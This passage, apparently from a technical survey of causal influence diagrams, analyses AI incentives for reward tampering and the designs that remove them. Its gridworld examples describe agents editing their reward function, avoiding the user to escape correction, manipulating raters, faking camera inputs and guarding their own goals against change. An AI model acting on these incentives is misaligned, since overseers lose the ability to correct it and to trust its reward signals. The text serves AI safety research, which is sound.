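A diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ if a path from $X$ to a utility node remains after the designer removes the information links that an optimal decision can ignore. There does not have to be a path from the decision to $X$.

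Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance. The lecturer has also just read the reviews of a recent research paper, which have nothing to do with the class.

| Variable | Can the decision change it? | Can it change test results? | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
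|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | yes | yes | possible | possible |
| Student illness | no | yes, through attendance | possible | ruled out |
| Reviews of the paper | no | no | ruled out | ruled out |

The reviews show why the designer first has to remove some information links. The lecturer knows the reviews when deciding, so a chain of arrows runs from the reviews through the decision to the results. But an optimal decision doesn't depend on the reviews, so the designer removes the link from the reviews to the decision, which breaks the chain.

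In the three-step reward diagram, the initial parameters $\Theta_1$ and the intended parameters $\Theta_*$ are like student illness. The agent might get more reward if its users had wanted something else from the start, but no action in the diagram can change what they wanted.

If a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$, it also admits value of control for $X$, since a path from the decision through $X$ to utility contains a path from $X$ to utility. This need not hold in a particular numerical model, because the incentive concerns control the agent already has, while value of control measures the benefit of further control. The toy agent has an incentive on $\Theta$, but $\Theta$ has no value of control because the agent already gets the maximum of 10 by editing.

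If the diagram is accurate, the instrumental control incentive is a better guide than value of control to what an agent will do. Value of control is still worth checking when the designer may have overlooked an influence. Everitt and colleagues compare a variable that the diagram places out of the agent's reach to the strength of gravity, which people may wish were lower but cannot change. But if the diagram is only an approximation, the agent may find a way to influence the variable, as with the bug in Super Mario, and it could gain from doing so if the variable has value of control.

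### Influence that only informs

In a problem with several steps, a variable $O$ sometimes affects utility only through the agent's later actions, meaning that every path from $O$ to utility passes through at least one of them. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this case in the reward tampering paper. Here, the agent's only reason to influence $O$ is to make it more informative about something else.

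A sensor illustrates the difference. Let $Z$ be the result of a hidden fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and let $O$ be the reading of a sensor that is supposed to show $Z$. The agent's first action can clean the sensor so that the reading is correct, leave it giving random readings, or jam it so that it always shows 1. In one version, the agent then sees the reading, guesses $Z$, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess. In the other version, the agent makes no guess, and its reward is the reading.

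| First action | Expected reward when the agent guesses $Z$ | Expected reward when the reward is the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the sensor | 1 | 1/2 |
| Leave it faulty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Jam it at 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the guessing version, the only path from the reading to the reward goes through the agent's guess. A false reading would only mislead the agent, so the agent cleans the sensor. In the other version, an arrow goes directly from the reading to the reward, and the agent jams the sensor, which is input tampering.

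The plain path test flags the reading in both versions, because each has a path from the first action through the reading to the reward. To tell the versions apart, the designer has to check whether the path passes through another action that the same agent takes for the same objective. If a fixed rule or another person made the guess, the agent could be better off feeding that guesser a false reading.

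The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues makes a parallel distinction for value of control, between incentives for direct control and incentives for information. In its calorie recommender example, more physical activity would improve fitness directly, while updating the step counter's firmware would help only by making the step count more accurate and so improving the recommendation. Both incentives can apply to the same variable. An incentive for information can also be harmful, as in the paper's example of a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

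### Problems with more than one decision

A diagram with one decision is enough for supervised learning and for problems in which the agent makes a single choice after seeing some information. If the agent acts many times, the diagram needs some preparation before the test applies.

The designer can treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision, replacing all the action nodes with a single node that has arrows to everything any action could influence. The test then works as before, but it can no longer be used to identify influence that is useful only for the information it gives the agent, because the graph has no later actions for a path to pass through.

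The other option is to analyze one action at a time, with a fixed policy for the others. A fixed policy is a function, so each of the other actions becomes a chance node, and its information links become causal arrows. The earlier analysis of $A_1$ can use this method by treating $A_2$ as a chance node.

The result can depend on which policies are fixed for the other decisions. In Carey's example, an agent sets the two dials of a combination lock, one after the other, and earns 1 if the lock opens. The combination is 9, 9. If the agent has set the first dial to 9, it has an incentive on the second dial, because any setting other than 9 would lose the reward. If it has set the first dial to 8, it has no incentive on the second, because the lock stays shut whatever it does next.

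Carey therefore separates four claims about an incentive at a given decision. The incentive may exist under every policy at the agent's other decisions, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy of any kind. Each claim implies the next. To apply the single-decision test, the designer turns every other decision into a chance node and looks for a path. Carey proves that if none exists, all four claims are false, because the proof of the original theorem covers every possible function at the chance nodes, and so every policy the agent might follow at its other decisions. Certifying a multi-step agent therefore requires one search for each of its decisions.

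The related question of which observations an optimal agent needs is harder to answer for diagrams with several decisions. Carey reports an exact test for one class of these diagrams, called soluble, and his thesis makes only partial progress towards one for the rest.

The results also assume a single agent. Carey warns that if another party observes the agent's policy and responds strategically, the policy can have effects through paths missing from the graph, and an incentive may exist where the single-agent test rules it out. The proof fails in this case because it holds the functions at all other nodes fixed while the agent's policy varies. The other party could be an engineer who studies the agent's policy and then rewrites the reward function in response.

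### The same test for intention

An incentive is a fact about an objective and an environment. Whether an agent acted in order to bring something about is a separate question, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention to answer it. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would have lit the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

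The formal version compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat{\pi}$. In the simplest case, with one variable $X$, the agent intends the outcome of $X$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[\mathcal{U}_{X_\pi}].$$

The full definition allows for several outcomes that give a sufficient reason only together, and for outcomes that the agent intends in some circumstances but not others. It requires the smallest set that satisfies the inequality, which excludes side effects.

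By this definition, the toy agent intends to have an edited reward function, because its own policy earns 10 and an agent that gathered while $\Theta$ was edited anyway would also earn 10. The test for an instrumental control incentive makes the opposite comparison, in which the agent still edits but the edited function is taken away. Ward and colleagues' definition also normally uses a model of what the agent believes, whereas a claim about an instrumental control incentive usually concerns the environment as it is. In another of their examples, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

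Despite these differences, Ward and colleagues prove that the same graphical test applies to intention. An agent can intend an outcome of $X$ only if a directed path runs from its decision through $X$ to its utility. For every graph with such a path, there is some model in which the agent does intend the outcome. If no such path runs through the reward process, that rules out both intentional tampering and the incentive to tamper, as long as the agent's own model of the world also lacks the path.

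Ward and colleagues also turn the definition into an experiment that doesn't require access to an agent's beliefs. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They apply this to published results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so by the definition it intended to get the coin.

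Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user's message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They conclude that the model had intended to get an ambulance sent.

Another of their trials shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 probably refused because the added sentence made the subject of the request obvious, but the test, taken at face value, implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Words added to a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also affect the response in other ways, whereas the intervention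 in the definition changes one variable and leaves the rest of the causal model alone.

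## Designs that fix the reward function or put it out of reach

To prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward, the designer must break every chain of arrows from the agent's action through the installed reward parameters to its reward, such as $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. Isolation removes the arrow from the action to the parameters. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues remove the arrow from the parameters to the reward by scoring the states the agent expects to bring about with a reward function other than the one those parameters define.

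| Design | Reward for a future state $S_t$ in the plan made at step $k$ | Can the action at step $k$ change the function that does the scoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ | Yes |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ | No, because $\Theta_k$ is in place before the agent acts |
| Direct learning | $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$ | No, because $\Theta_*$ is what the user wants |
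| Counterfactual reward function | $R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t)$ | No, because $\tilde\Theta_t$ depends on a policy that the agent does not choose |

Changing the scoring function does not always remove every motive to tamper. The installed parameters may still matter to the agent because they steer its later actions or because they contain information. For each design, Everitt and colleagues therefore use the diagram to argue which motives remain, and they list the assumptions behind the argument.

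### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues credit current-reward-function optimisation to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem in 2007 while designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. At step $k$ the agent simulates the states that would follow from each policy and scores them all with the function it has at that moment. The objective changes from

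$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The formulas for the two agents differ only in a subscript, but the agents need different models. A standard agent can plan with a model that predicts rewards, and a good one correctly predicts that tampering will increase reward. A current-reward-function agent needs a model that predicts states. It applies its own reward function to the predicted states, so it must be able to query that function at will. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) remark in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows the function's parameters.

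In the toy model, the agent chooses between gathering a diamond and editing its reward function. Freezing $\Theta$ at its initial value, intact, reverses the agent's preference:

| Decision | Diamonds $S$ | Function afterwards | Standard reward | Reward with $\Theta$ frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gather | 1 | intact | 1 | 1 |
| edit | 0 | edited | 10 | 0 |

The agent can still edit the function, but doing so now just leaves it with one fewer diamond. However, freezing the function does not correct any flaws in it. If somebody had installed the edited version before the agent started, both actions would score 10 and the agent would have no reason to gather.

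*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that maximises its expected sum of rewards and can take an action called "rewire", which fixes every future reward at a constant higher than any reward it could earn legitimately. The paper proves that rewiring gives the agent a higher expected total than any legitimate course of action. The proof depends on the rewired signal counting towards that total, which it does not under current-reward-function optimisation.

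### An agent that plans for its own change of aims

At step 2 the agent plans again, using $\Theta_2$. If someone has corrected the reward function in the meantime, the agent now pursues a different goal. In the gridworld it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Such self-contradiction is called time-inconsistency, and a designer has to decide what the agent should assume about it when planning.

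One option is an agent that predicts the change. Everitt and colleagues call it TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. Its diagram treats each step as a separate decision-maker with its own rewards, so that $R^1_3$ is the value of the third state according to the function at step 1. No arrow leads from $\Theta_2$ to $R^1_3$, but a longer chain remains:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3.$$

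The reward function installed at step 2 determines what the agent does at step 2, which affects how well the outcome rates under the step 1 function. Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 2) that, under three assumptions about the reward function, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for that function is to preserve it.

A small calculation shows how preservation can cause problems. Suppose the agent can bring one item to the goal area. The item sits there for 6 steps if the agent walks past the user, and for 4 if it takes a detour to avoid the user. The initial reward function gives $+1$ per step for a rock and $-1$ for a diamond, and the user reverses these values.

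| Route | What the agent will deliver | Score by the starting function | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | a diamond | −6 | +6 |
| Detour | a rock | +4 | −4 |

A TI-considering agent compares $-6$ with $+4$ and takes the detour. The optimal agent in the full gridworld behaves the same way. It avoids the user and the parameter tiles, keeps the incorrect reward function it started with, and gathers rocks. It never rewrites anything to inflate its score, but avoiding the user's correction also counts as tampering.

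"Preserving" the reward function here only means keeping the agent's later actions optimal by its present standards, so the agent has no reason to oppose a change that doesn't affect those actions, such as doubling every reward. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) draws a similar distinction for a simulated agent that makes cars. The agent avoids actions that change its reward function if the new function would be "materially different", meaning that a successor using it would choose actions that no longer maximise the original. The agent also has an incentive to block any physical processes that could corrupt the function.

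An earlier theorem explains why any capable planner of this type protects its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its goal with a function that always returns 1, the highest possible value. The paper compares three agents. The first judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, as a standard reinforcement learner does, so replacing its goal is optimal. The second judges the future by its present goal and correctly predicts that a modified version of itself would play worse chess, so it leaves its goal alone. The third also uses its present goal but fails to predict that a modification would change its behaviour, so it is indifferent to being modified.

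The proof for the agent that predicts correctly works by induction over time steps. If the agent's current policy is optimal by the original goal, then switching to a policy that would ever act worse by that goal lowers the expected total, so the agent does not switch. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies at the next step. Bill Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not modify its goal if it does so only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem drops that requirement, so it holds however the agent breaks ties. It covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a modified policy could still act badly in situations that never arise.

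According to Everitt and Filan's paper, such an agent would also oppose designers who discover that they specified its goal wrongly. If it is supposed to learn its goal over time, it would have reason to make itself stop learning. It might also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploration usually lowers the expected total. This resistance to change is useful protection for a designer who has the right reward function and fears accidents, but most designers don't have the right one at the start, so Claim 2 offers them little comfort.

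### An agent that ignores the change

The other option comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. At step 1, a TI-ignoring agent chooses its action as if it would also choose every later action to maximise reward according to $\Theta_1$. It will actually replan at step 2 with $\Theta_2$, but it doesn't account for this at step 1.

The diagram of this objective has no arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the imagined later actions, because the agent assumes that it will not look at the new function. This removes the path through $A_2$, and no other path runs from $\Theta_2$ to the rewards $R^1$. Claim 3 states that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the installed reward function, whether to preserve it or to inflate it.

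In the small calculation, the agent expects to deliver a rock whichever way it goes, so it values the route past the user at $+6$ and the detour at $+4$, and it walks past the user. The user corrects the reward function, the agent replans, and it delivers a diamond. In the gridworld, the optimal TI-ignoring agent also gathers diamonds as the designers intended, without avoiding the user or touching the parameter tiles.

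The good result depends partly on the layout. The user's tile is right next to the agent's starting point, on the short way to the rocks and the goal area, while the parameter tiles are out of the way in a corner. Claim 3 is only that the agent gains nothing by avoiding the user, not that it gains anything by visiting. If the user stood in a far corner, a TI-ignoring agent would push rocks for the whole episode without visiting the user. If a parameter tile lay on its shortest route, the agent would step on it. The indifferent agent in Everitt and Filan's theory may likewise damage its own circuitry by accident, because it scores the same with or without a modification to itself.

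TI-ignoring agents are simpler to program because they only have to predict states. A TI-considering agent has to work backward from the last step of the episode, finding the best action at each step for every state and every possible reward function. But a TI-ignoring agent's objective describes a future that will not happen, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this may limit how engineers can train it. Some familiar learning algorithms may implement one variant or the other without anyone having chosen it.

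Neither variant determines which version of a function should count as the current one. This matters most when the function represents a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first rates this influence at $-100$, but once converted he rates each further exposure at $+100$. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that always uses his initial ratings will leave him alone if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep influencing him and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues add that periodically relearning Bob's preferences may not help, because once converted he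 may ask to stay that way.

### The assumptions behind the missing arrows

Claims 2 and 3 depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues list the missing arrows as three assumptions, which they say would be easy to overlook without drawing the diagram.

Both variants need Assumption 1, which is that the installed function is private to the agent. The function affects the world only through the agent's actions, so no arrow runs from any $\Theta_t$ to a later state. The assumption fails if other people or programs can read the function and respond to it. An agent might then rewrite its function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate, and it would have a reason to do so under its present goal through the chain $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3$.

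A reward function can hardly be private when it sits in a user's head, because what people want influences what they do. Carroll and colleagues give an example from a variant of the cooking game Overcooked, in which a robot works with a human who comes to like whatever task they have been doing. The human starts out caring only about the score and about delivering plates. Putting one onion in a pot would make them like handling onions, so they would work differently and prefer a different division of labour. A robot that judges the future by the human's initial preferences therefore has an incentive to stop them from ever putting an onion in a pot, even where the onion would improve the score. The robot doesn't use the new preferences to judge outcomes, but it has a reason to prevent them because they would change what the human does.

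Assumption 2 is that the reward functions carry no information about how the world will develop. Given the state and the action, the next state must not depend on what the user intends, so no arrow runs from $\Theta_*$ to any state. In practice, people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, and some researchers use this to infer preferences from the state of the world. If the assumption fails, a TI-considering agent may gain by altering its reward function, because the user's reaction could give it useful information. A TI-ignoring agent does not need the assumption, because it plans as if it will never look at later reward functions. If the diagram also has a node for what the agent does not know about the laws of its environment, that node and the reward functions must not influence each other or share a common cause.

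Both variants assume that rewards are state-based (Assumption 3). When the agent uses its present function to score step $t$, the score must depend on the state at step $t$ and not on which reward function is in place then. A well-meaning designer could violate this assumption by adding a penalty for any change to the reward function. The arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $R^1_2$ would return, and a TI-ignoring agent would have a reason to avoid the user, whose corrections also change the function. Everitt and Filan's paper makes the related point that such a penalty is unnecessary and could rule out harmless modifications, such as one that lets the agent compute faster.

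Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems will often only partly satisfy these assumptions. They offer the assumptions as a checklist for judging, case by case, how much a violation matters.

### Learning the intended function directly

TI-ignoring agents accept correction but never plan for it. An agent that knew its reward function was provisional could prepare for several possible corrections and perhaps ask for one. To build such an agent, the designer must have it infer the intended reward function from the user's updates and ensure that its actions cannot shift the expected result of this inference. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable.

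In direct learning, the agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, the reward according to the intended function itself. It never sees $\Theta_*$ and never sees these rewards. It observes only the user's data $D_t$, which may be instructions, demonstrations or ratings, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\Theta_* \mid d, a) \propto P(\Theta_*)\, P(d \mid \Theta_*, a).$$

The best-known example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a human and an agent work for the same rewards but only the human knows what they are.

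No action can change $\Theta_*$, so the agent cannot tamper with the function that scores it, but its actions can influence the data. Everitt and colleagues restate their three assumptions for data: the user's data do not directly affect the state, the user's intentions do not affect how the state develops, and the rewards do not depend on the data. Every path from the data to a reward then passes through the agent's own later actions. Under Claim 4, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the data is to make them more informative about the intended function, just as an agent that has to guess a hidden coin toss gains by cleaning its sensor.

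Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, and it receives $+1$ per step for delivering the right item and $-1$ for the wrong one. With 6 steps left and no further information, delivering either item has an expected value of 0. If visiting the user takes one step and yields a reliable answer, the expected value rises to 5. Forging a note that says "rocks" gains the agent nothing, because it would write the same note whichever item the user wanted, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. In the gridworld, a direct learning agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an unreliable source, the agent would not revise its estimate based on information from that source.

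In reward modelling, a widely used method, people give feedback on the agent's behaviour and a learned model turns the feedback into rewards. In Everitt and colleagues' 2019 diagram of this method, the feedback depends on past actions and feeds directly into later rewards. A path therefore runs from an action through the feedback to the reward, so the agent may gain by manipulating the people who rate it. In their diagram of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the rewards come directly from the human's preferences, and the feedback only provides information about those preferences. But the data there are the human's own actions, which also change the state of the world the human shares with the agent. This violates Claim 4's assumption that the data are private, so the claim does not cover this case as it stands. The agent might influence the human's actions for the sake of their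 effects on the shared world.

An agent's incentive to seek information can be unwelcome. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. In the calculation above, getting a reliable answer immediately is worth 6 points to the agent, and the rocks-and-diamonds score subtracts nothing for the user's discomfort. The agent would hold back only if it already gave enough weight to the possibility that the user minds.

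*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an AI assistant that shares a human's goals when each of them sees only part of the situation. If the human bases each decision on its immediate reward, the assistant's best response may be to interfere with what she can observe, because her choices then reveal her preferences. This incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can communicate her preferences to the assistant.

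Direct learning also requires the designer to supply the likelihood $P(d \mid \Theta_*, a)$, which describes what users with different aims would do. The agent cannot learn this likelihood because it can never check a prediction about $\Theta_*$ against the truth. One common proposal assumes that users act more or less rationally to get what they want, but data that the agent has corrupted need not look rational, so this likelihood does not describe such data correctly. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent may also judge a genuine correction uninformative and ignore it.

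### The function that a harmless policy would have produced

The counterfactual reward function does not need a hand-written likelihood. The designer picks a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, that is not optimised for reward and should influence the user as little as possible. The agent then infers which reward function, $\tilde\Theta_t$, would have been installed at each step if it had followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ from the start. Its objective is $\sum_t R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t)$.

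The calculation resembles the two runs behind $U_{X_d}$. One run follows $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ and records the reward functions. The other follows the policy under consideration and records the states, which the agent then scores with the recorded functions. In practice the agent starts with incomplete knowledge, so it predicts how a policy would play out, infers from that what the user intends, and then works out which reward functions the user would have installed under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$.

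The diagram contains two copies of most variables, one for the actual course of events and one for the counterfactual course, with shared causes such as the user's intentions. The agent's actual actions cannot affect the counterfactual copy. The installed reward function, $\Theta_t$, influences the rewards only through what the agent learns from it. Claim 5 states that, under Assumptions 1 to 3, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the installed function is to make it more informative about its counterfactual counterpart.

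Suppose that $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ in the gridworld walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has explored the grid and learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the reward function would have come to reward diamonds under this policy. It therefore gathers diamonds, whatever values the floor tiles show.

Everitt and colleagues diagrammed an earlier use of the idea in their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks. Consider a system that earns its reward by predicting a share price. If traders trust it, it can make a company's shares collapse by predicting that they will be worthless in a week, then earn full reward for accuracy. Armstrong proposed a counterfactual oracle, whose answer is instead scored against what would happen if nobody read it. The system can still influence the real price but earns nothing by doing so.

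If users update the reward function by the same mechanisms in the actual and counterfactual worlds, the agent can estimate the counterfactual function from experience. This approach has a drawback when a user learns from what the agent actually does. Suppose the user sees that pushing diamonds cracks the floor and changes the reward function to account for it. Under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ no diamond would have moved and the user would have changed nothing, so the agent may disregard the correction. As a safeguard for both forms of uninfluenceable learning, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring with respect to the learning process itself, so that it has no motive to stop the user from replacing that process with one that simply returns the current reward function. The agent would then behave like an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

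Carroll and colleagues object to a similar design, in which the system judges events by the preferences a person would have had if the system had done nothing. One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life if he took it up. Left alone, he would keep the ambition without acting on it. A system that judges by those preferences pushes him into poetry, and he is miserable. The system has no influence over the counterfactual reward function, but the preferences behind that function still lead to harm. A proof that the system has no incentive to tamper would not prevent this.

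### Stickers on the camera lens

All of these designs assume that the reward function receives accurate information about the state. Everitt and colleagues use another version of rocks and diamonds to drop that assumption. The agent sees only four tiles, those above it and to its right, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the most recent view of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, but trying to add a fifth fake clears them all.

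The agent earns the most by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. Formally, each observation depends on the state and on parameters $\Theta^O_t$ that describe how the camera relates to the world, and the agent's motive runs along

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

Claim 6 states that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. Freezing the reward function does not prevent this, because a frozen function that scores observations will score fake ones as highly as real ones. Similarly, Everitt and Filan's 2016 theorem shows that the chess program will not change its goal, but does not rule out the program altering the chessboard software to report a win.

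When the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason not to ruin the camera, because it needs the view to navigate. The diagram shows this with arrows from the observation to the agent's next action. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent no longer has this reason for restraint, and its net incentive to tamper grows.

### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and observed, rather than only on its latest observation. In the sticker version of the gridworld, a history-based reward function could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, then steps to the right, and then stops, which is an optimal way to deliver the diamond. A detour to the sticker tiles would get no reward, however many diamonds the camera showed afterwards.

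Claim 7 generalises the example. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a history-based reward function exists that avoids input tampering, because the record shows whether the agent has followed that policy. This result is weaker than the certificates for function tampering because the diagram still contains the path from the action through the camera to the reward, so safety depends on the reward values the designer chooses. Everitt and colleagues call the solution conceptually simple but perhaps impractical, since a designer who could write down the policy in that much detail could usually program it directly. A useful reward function would have to recognise success achieved in many ways, including ways that let the agent distort the evidence.

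History-based rewards don't prevent the agent from replacing the reward function either, because the old function no longer determines the reward once a new one is in place. A designer can combine history-based rewards with current-reward-function optimisation, so that the old function still scores the plan.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the state rather than its observations. An agent that plans with a predictive model usually keeps a compact summary of its history, called a belief state $B_t$, which contains the information it needs to predict what it will see next. The summary might be a list of probabilities for the possible states, or the internal activity of a neural network. The reward becomes $R(B_t; \Theta)$, and observations affect it only through the beliefs.

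If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens, the next observation shows a diamond. The agent has no reason to add a real diamond to its belief state, because it knows that it has just visited the sticker tile, and because clearing the lens later would reveal an empty goal area. A model that predicts such observations well must keep track of where the real diamonds are. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, in the sticker gridworld, there is a belief-based reward function that encourages the intended task.

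The agent might now tamper with the predictive model instead, since that model determines what the belief states mean. Suppose one model represents 90 per cent confidence in state 1, rather than state 2, as the pair $(0.9, 0.1)$, and a later model represents the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function that reads the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour. Either tampering or further training could cause this switch.

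The designer faces the same choice as with the reward function. A TI-considering agent judges the future by the beliefs its present model would form and knows that a later model will guide its later actions. Its diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{PM}_2 \to A_2 \to B^1_3 \to R^1_3,$$

where $\Theta^{PM}$ is the predictive model and $B^1_3$ the belief that the model from step 1 would hold at step 3. Claim 8 states that this agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve the model. That is awkward for a model its engineers intend to keep training. The agent could also protect its aims by accepting the new model and adjusting the reward function to match. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model would guide all its later actions, and the path disappears. According to Claim 9, it has no instrumental goal to influence the predictive model, provided that the reward function is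 fixed and the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Claim 9 protects the model but does not guarantee that the reward function interprets it correctly. If the function treats some unusual belief state as "diamond delivered", the agent gains by bringing about whatever situation produces that state. Everitt and colleagues class this as gaming a bad reward function. They point out that because the agent has no motive to scramble its own model, there is a stable relationship between states and beliefs that someone could decipher, at least in principle. The designer still has to decipher it, which may be most of the work when the belief state is the activity of a neural network. They leave it to experiment whether training can encourage agents to hold beliefs that people can read.

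The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. A belief state summarises the agent's history and can contain only what that history reveals. If no observation ever showed whether the diamonds had arrived, training a model to predict observations would not encourage it to represent this. The reward function can help by rewarding the agent only when the evidence is clear, which gives it an incentive to produce clear evidence where it can.

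### Present values and hidden variables

Everitt and colleagues combine TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimisation with belief-based rewards in one diagram. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, the resulting agent has no instrumental goal for either kind of tampering. Apart from history-based rewards, all the designs keep a sensitive variable off the path to reward in one or both of two ways.

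A designer can have the agent evaluate future outcomes using the current version of a variable it might otherwise tamper with. Current-reward-function optimisation does this with the reward function, belief-based rewards do it with the predictive model, and the two forms of uninfluenceable learning do it with the process that turns the user's data into a reward function. The drawback is time-inconsistency. Because the variable will keep changing, the designer must decide whether the agent should plan for the change, in which case it may resist it, or ignore the change and lose the chance to prepare.

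Alternatively, the designer can evaluate future outcomes using a hidden variable that the agent's actions cannot affect, such as the user's intention in direct learning or the imagined reward function in the counterfactual design. The agent can then anticipate corrections and even seek them out. Hidden variables are harder to specify because the agent cannot observe them, and objectives that contain them take more computation to optimise. Both methods are special cases of path-specific objectives, in which the designer chooses directly which causal paths from action to reward count.

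## Path-specific objectives

Each design that keeps the reward process off the path to reward removes particular arrows from a particular diagram. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the method. The designer chooses a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to reward, then trains the agent only on the effect its actions have on reward through other paths. That part could be the reward process, a user's political beliefs or a share price.

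### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is subtle, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" gives five reasons why a state may be subtle. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, as with a user's political views. People may agree that a ranking exists but not trust the designers to write it down. The reward may be unenforceable, as when the state is the reward function itself, because an agent that rewrites it may also remove any penalty for doing so. The law may forbid the reward, since an agent rewarded for moving the price of an asset could be manipulating a market. Finally, the designers may leave the state out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law and ignores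 the political consequences.

The state at each step consists of a delicate state $Z_t$ and a robust state $S_t$, which is everything else. For reward function tampering, $Z_t$ is the installed reward function $\Theta_t$. In the general diagram, each component's next value depends on the current values of both components and on the agent's action, and the reward can depend on both components.

The agent still has an incentive to control $Z$ when $Z$ is left out of the reward, because $Z$ also affects $S$. A recommendation system rewarded only for clicks gains by making its users' tastes more predictable, as the personal assistant did. The path-specific method removes that gain, but it makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it.

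### Effects along chosen paths

The method builds on Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect. In his example of the drug and the aspirin, the manufacturer may want to know whether the drug would still work if it stopped causing headaches. To find out, the manufacturer needs to switch off the drug's influence on headaches and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Setting every patient's headaches to zero would also remove headaches that have other causes.

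To define such an effect for a change in $X$ from a reference value $x^*$ to a new value $x$, the analyst chooses a set $g$ of arrows whose influence will count. Every variable keeps its own function but may now receive its parents' values from two different sources. Along an arrow in $g$, it receives the parent's value in the modified model. Along any other arrow, it receives the value the parent would have had under $x^*$. The $g$-specific effect on $Y$ is the change in $Y$ in this modified model $M_g$:

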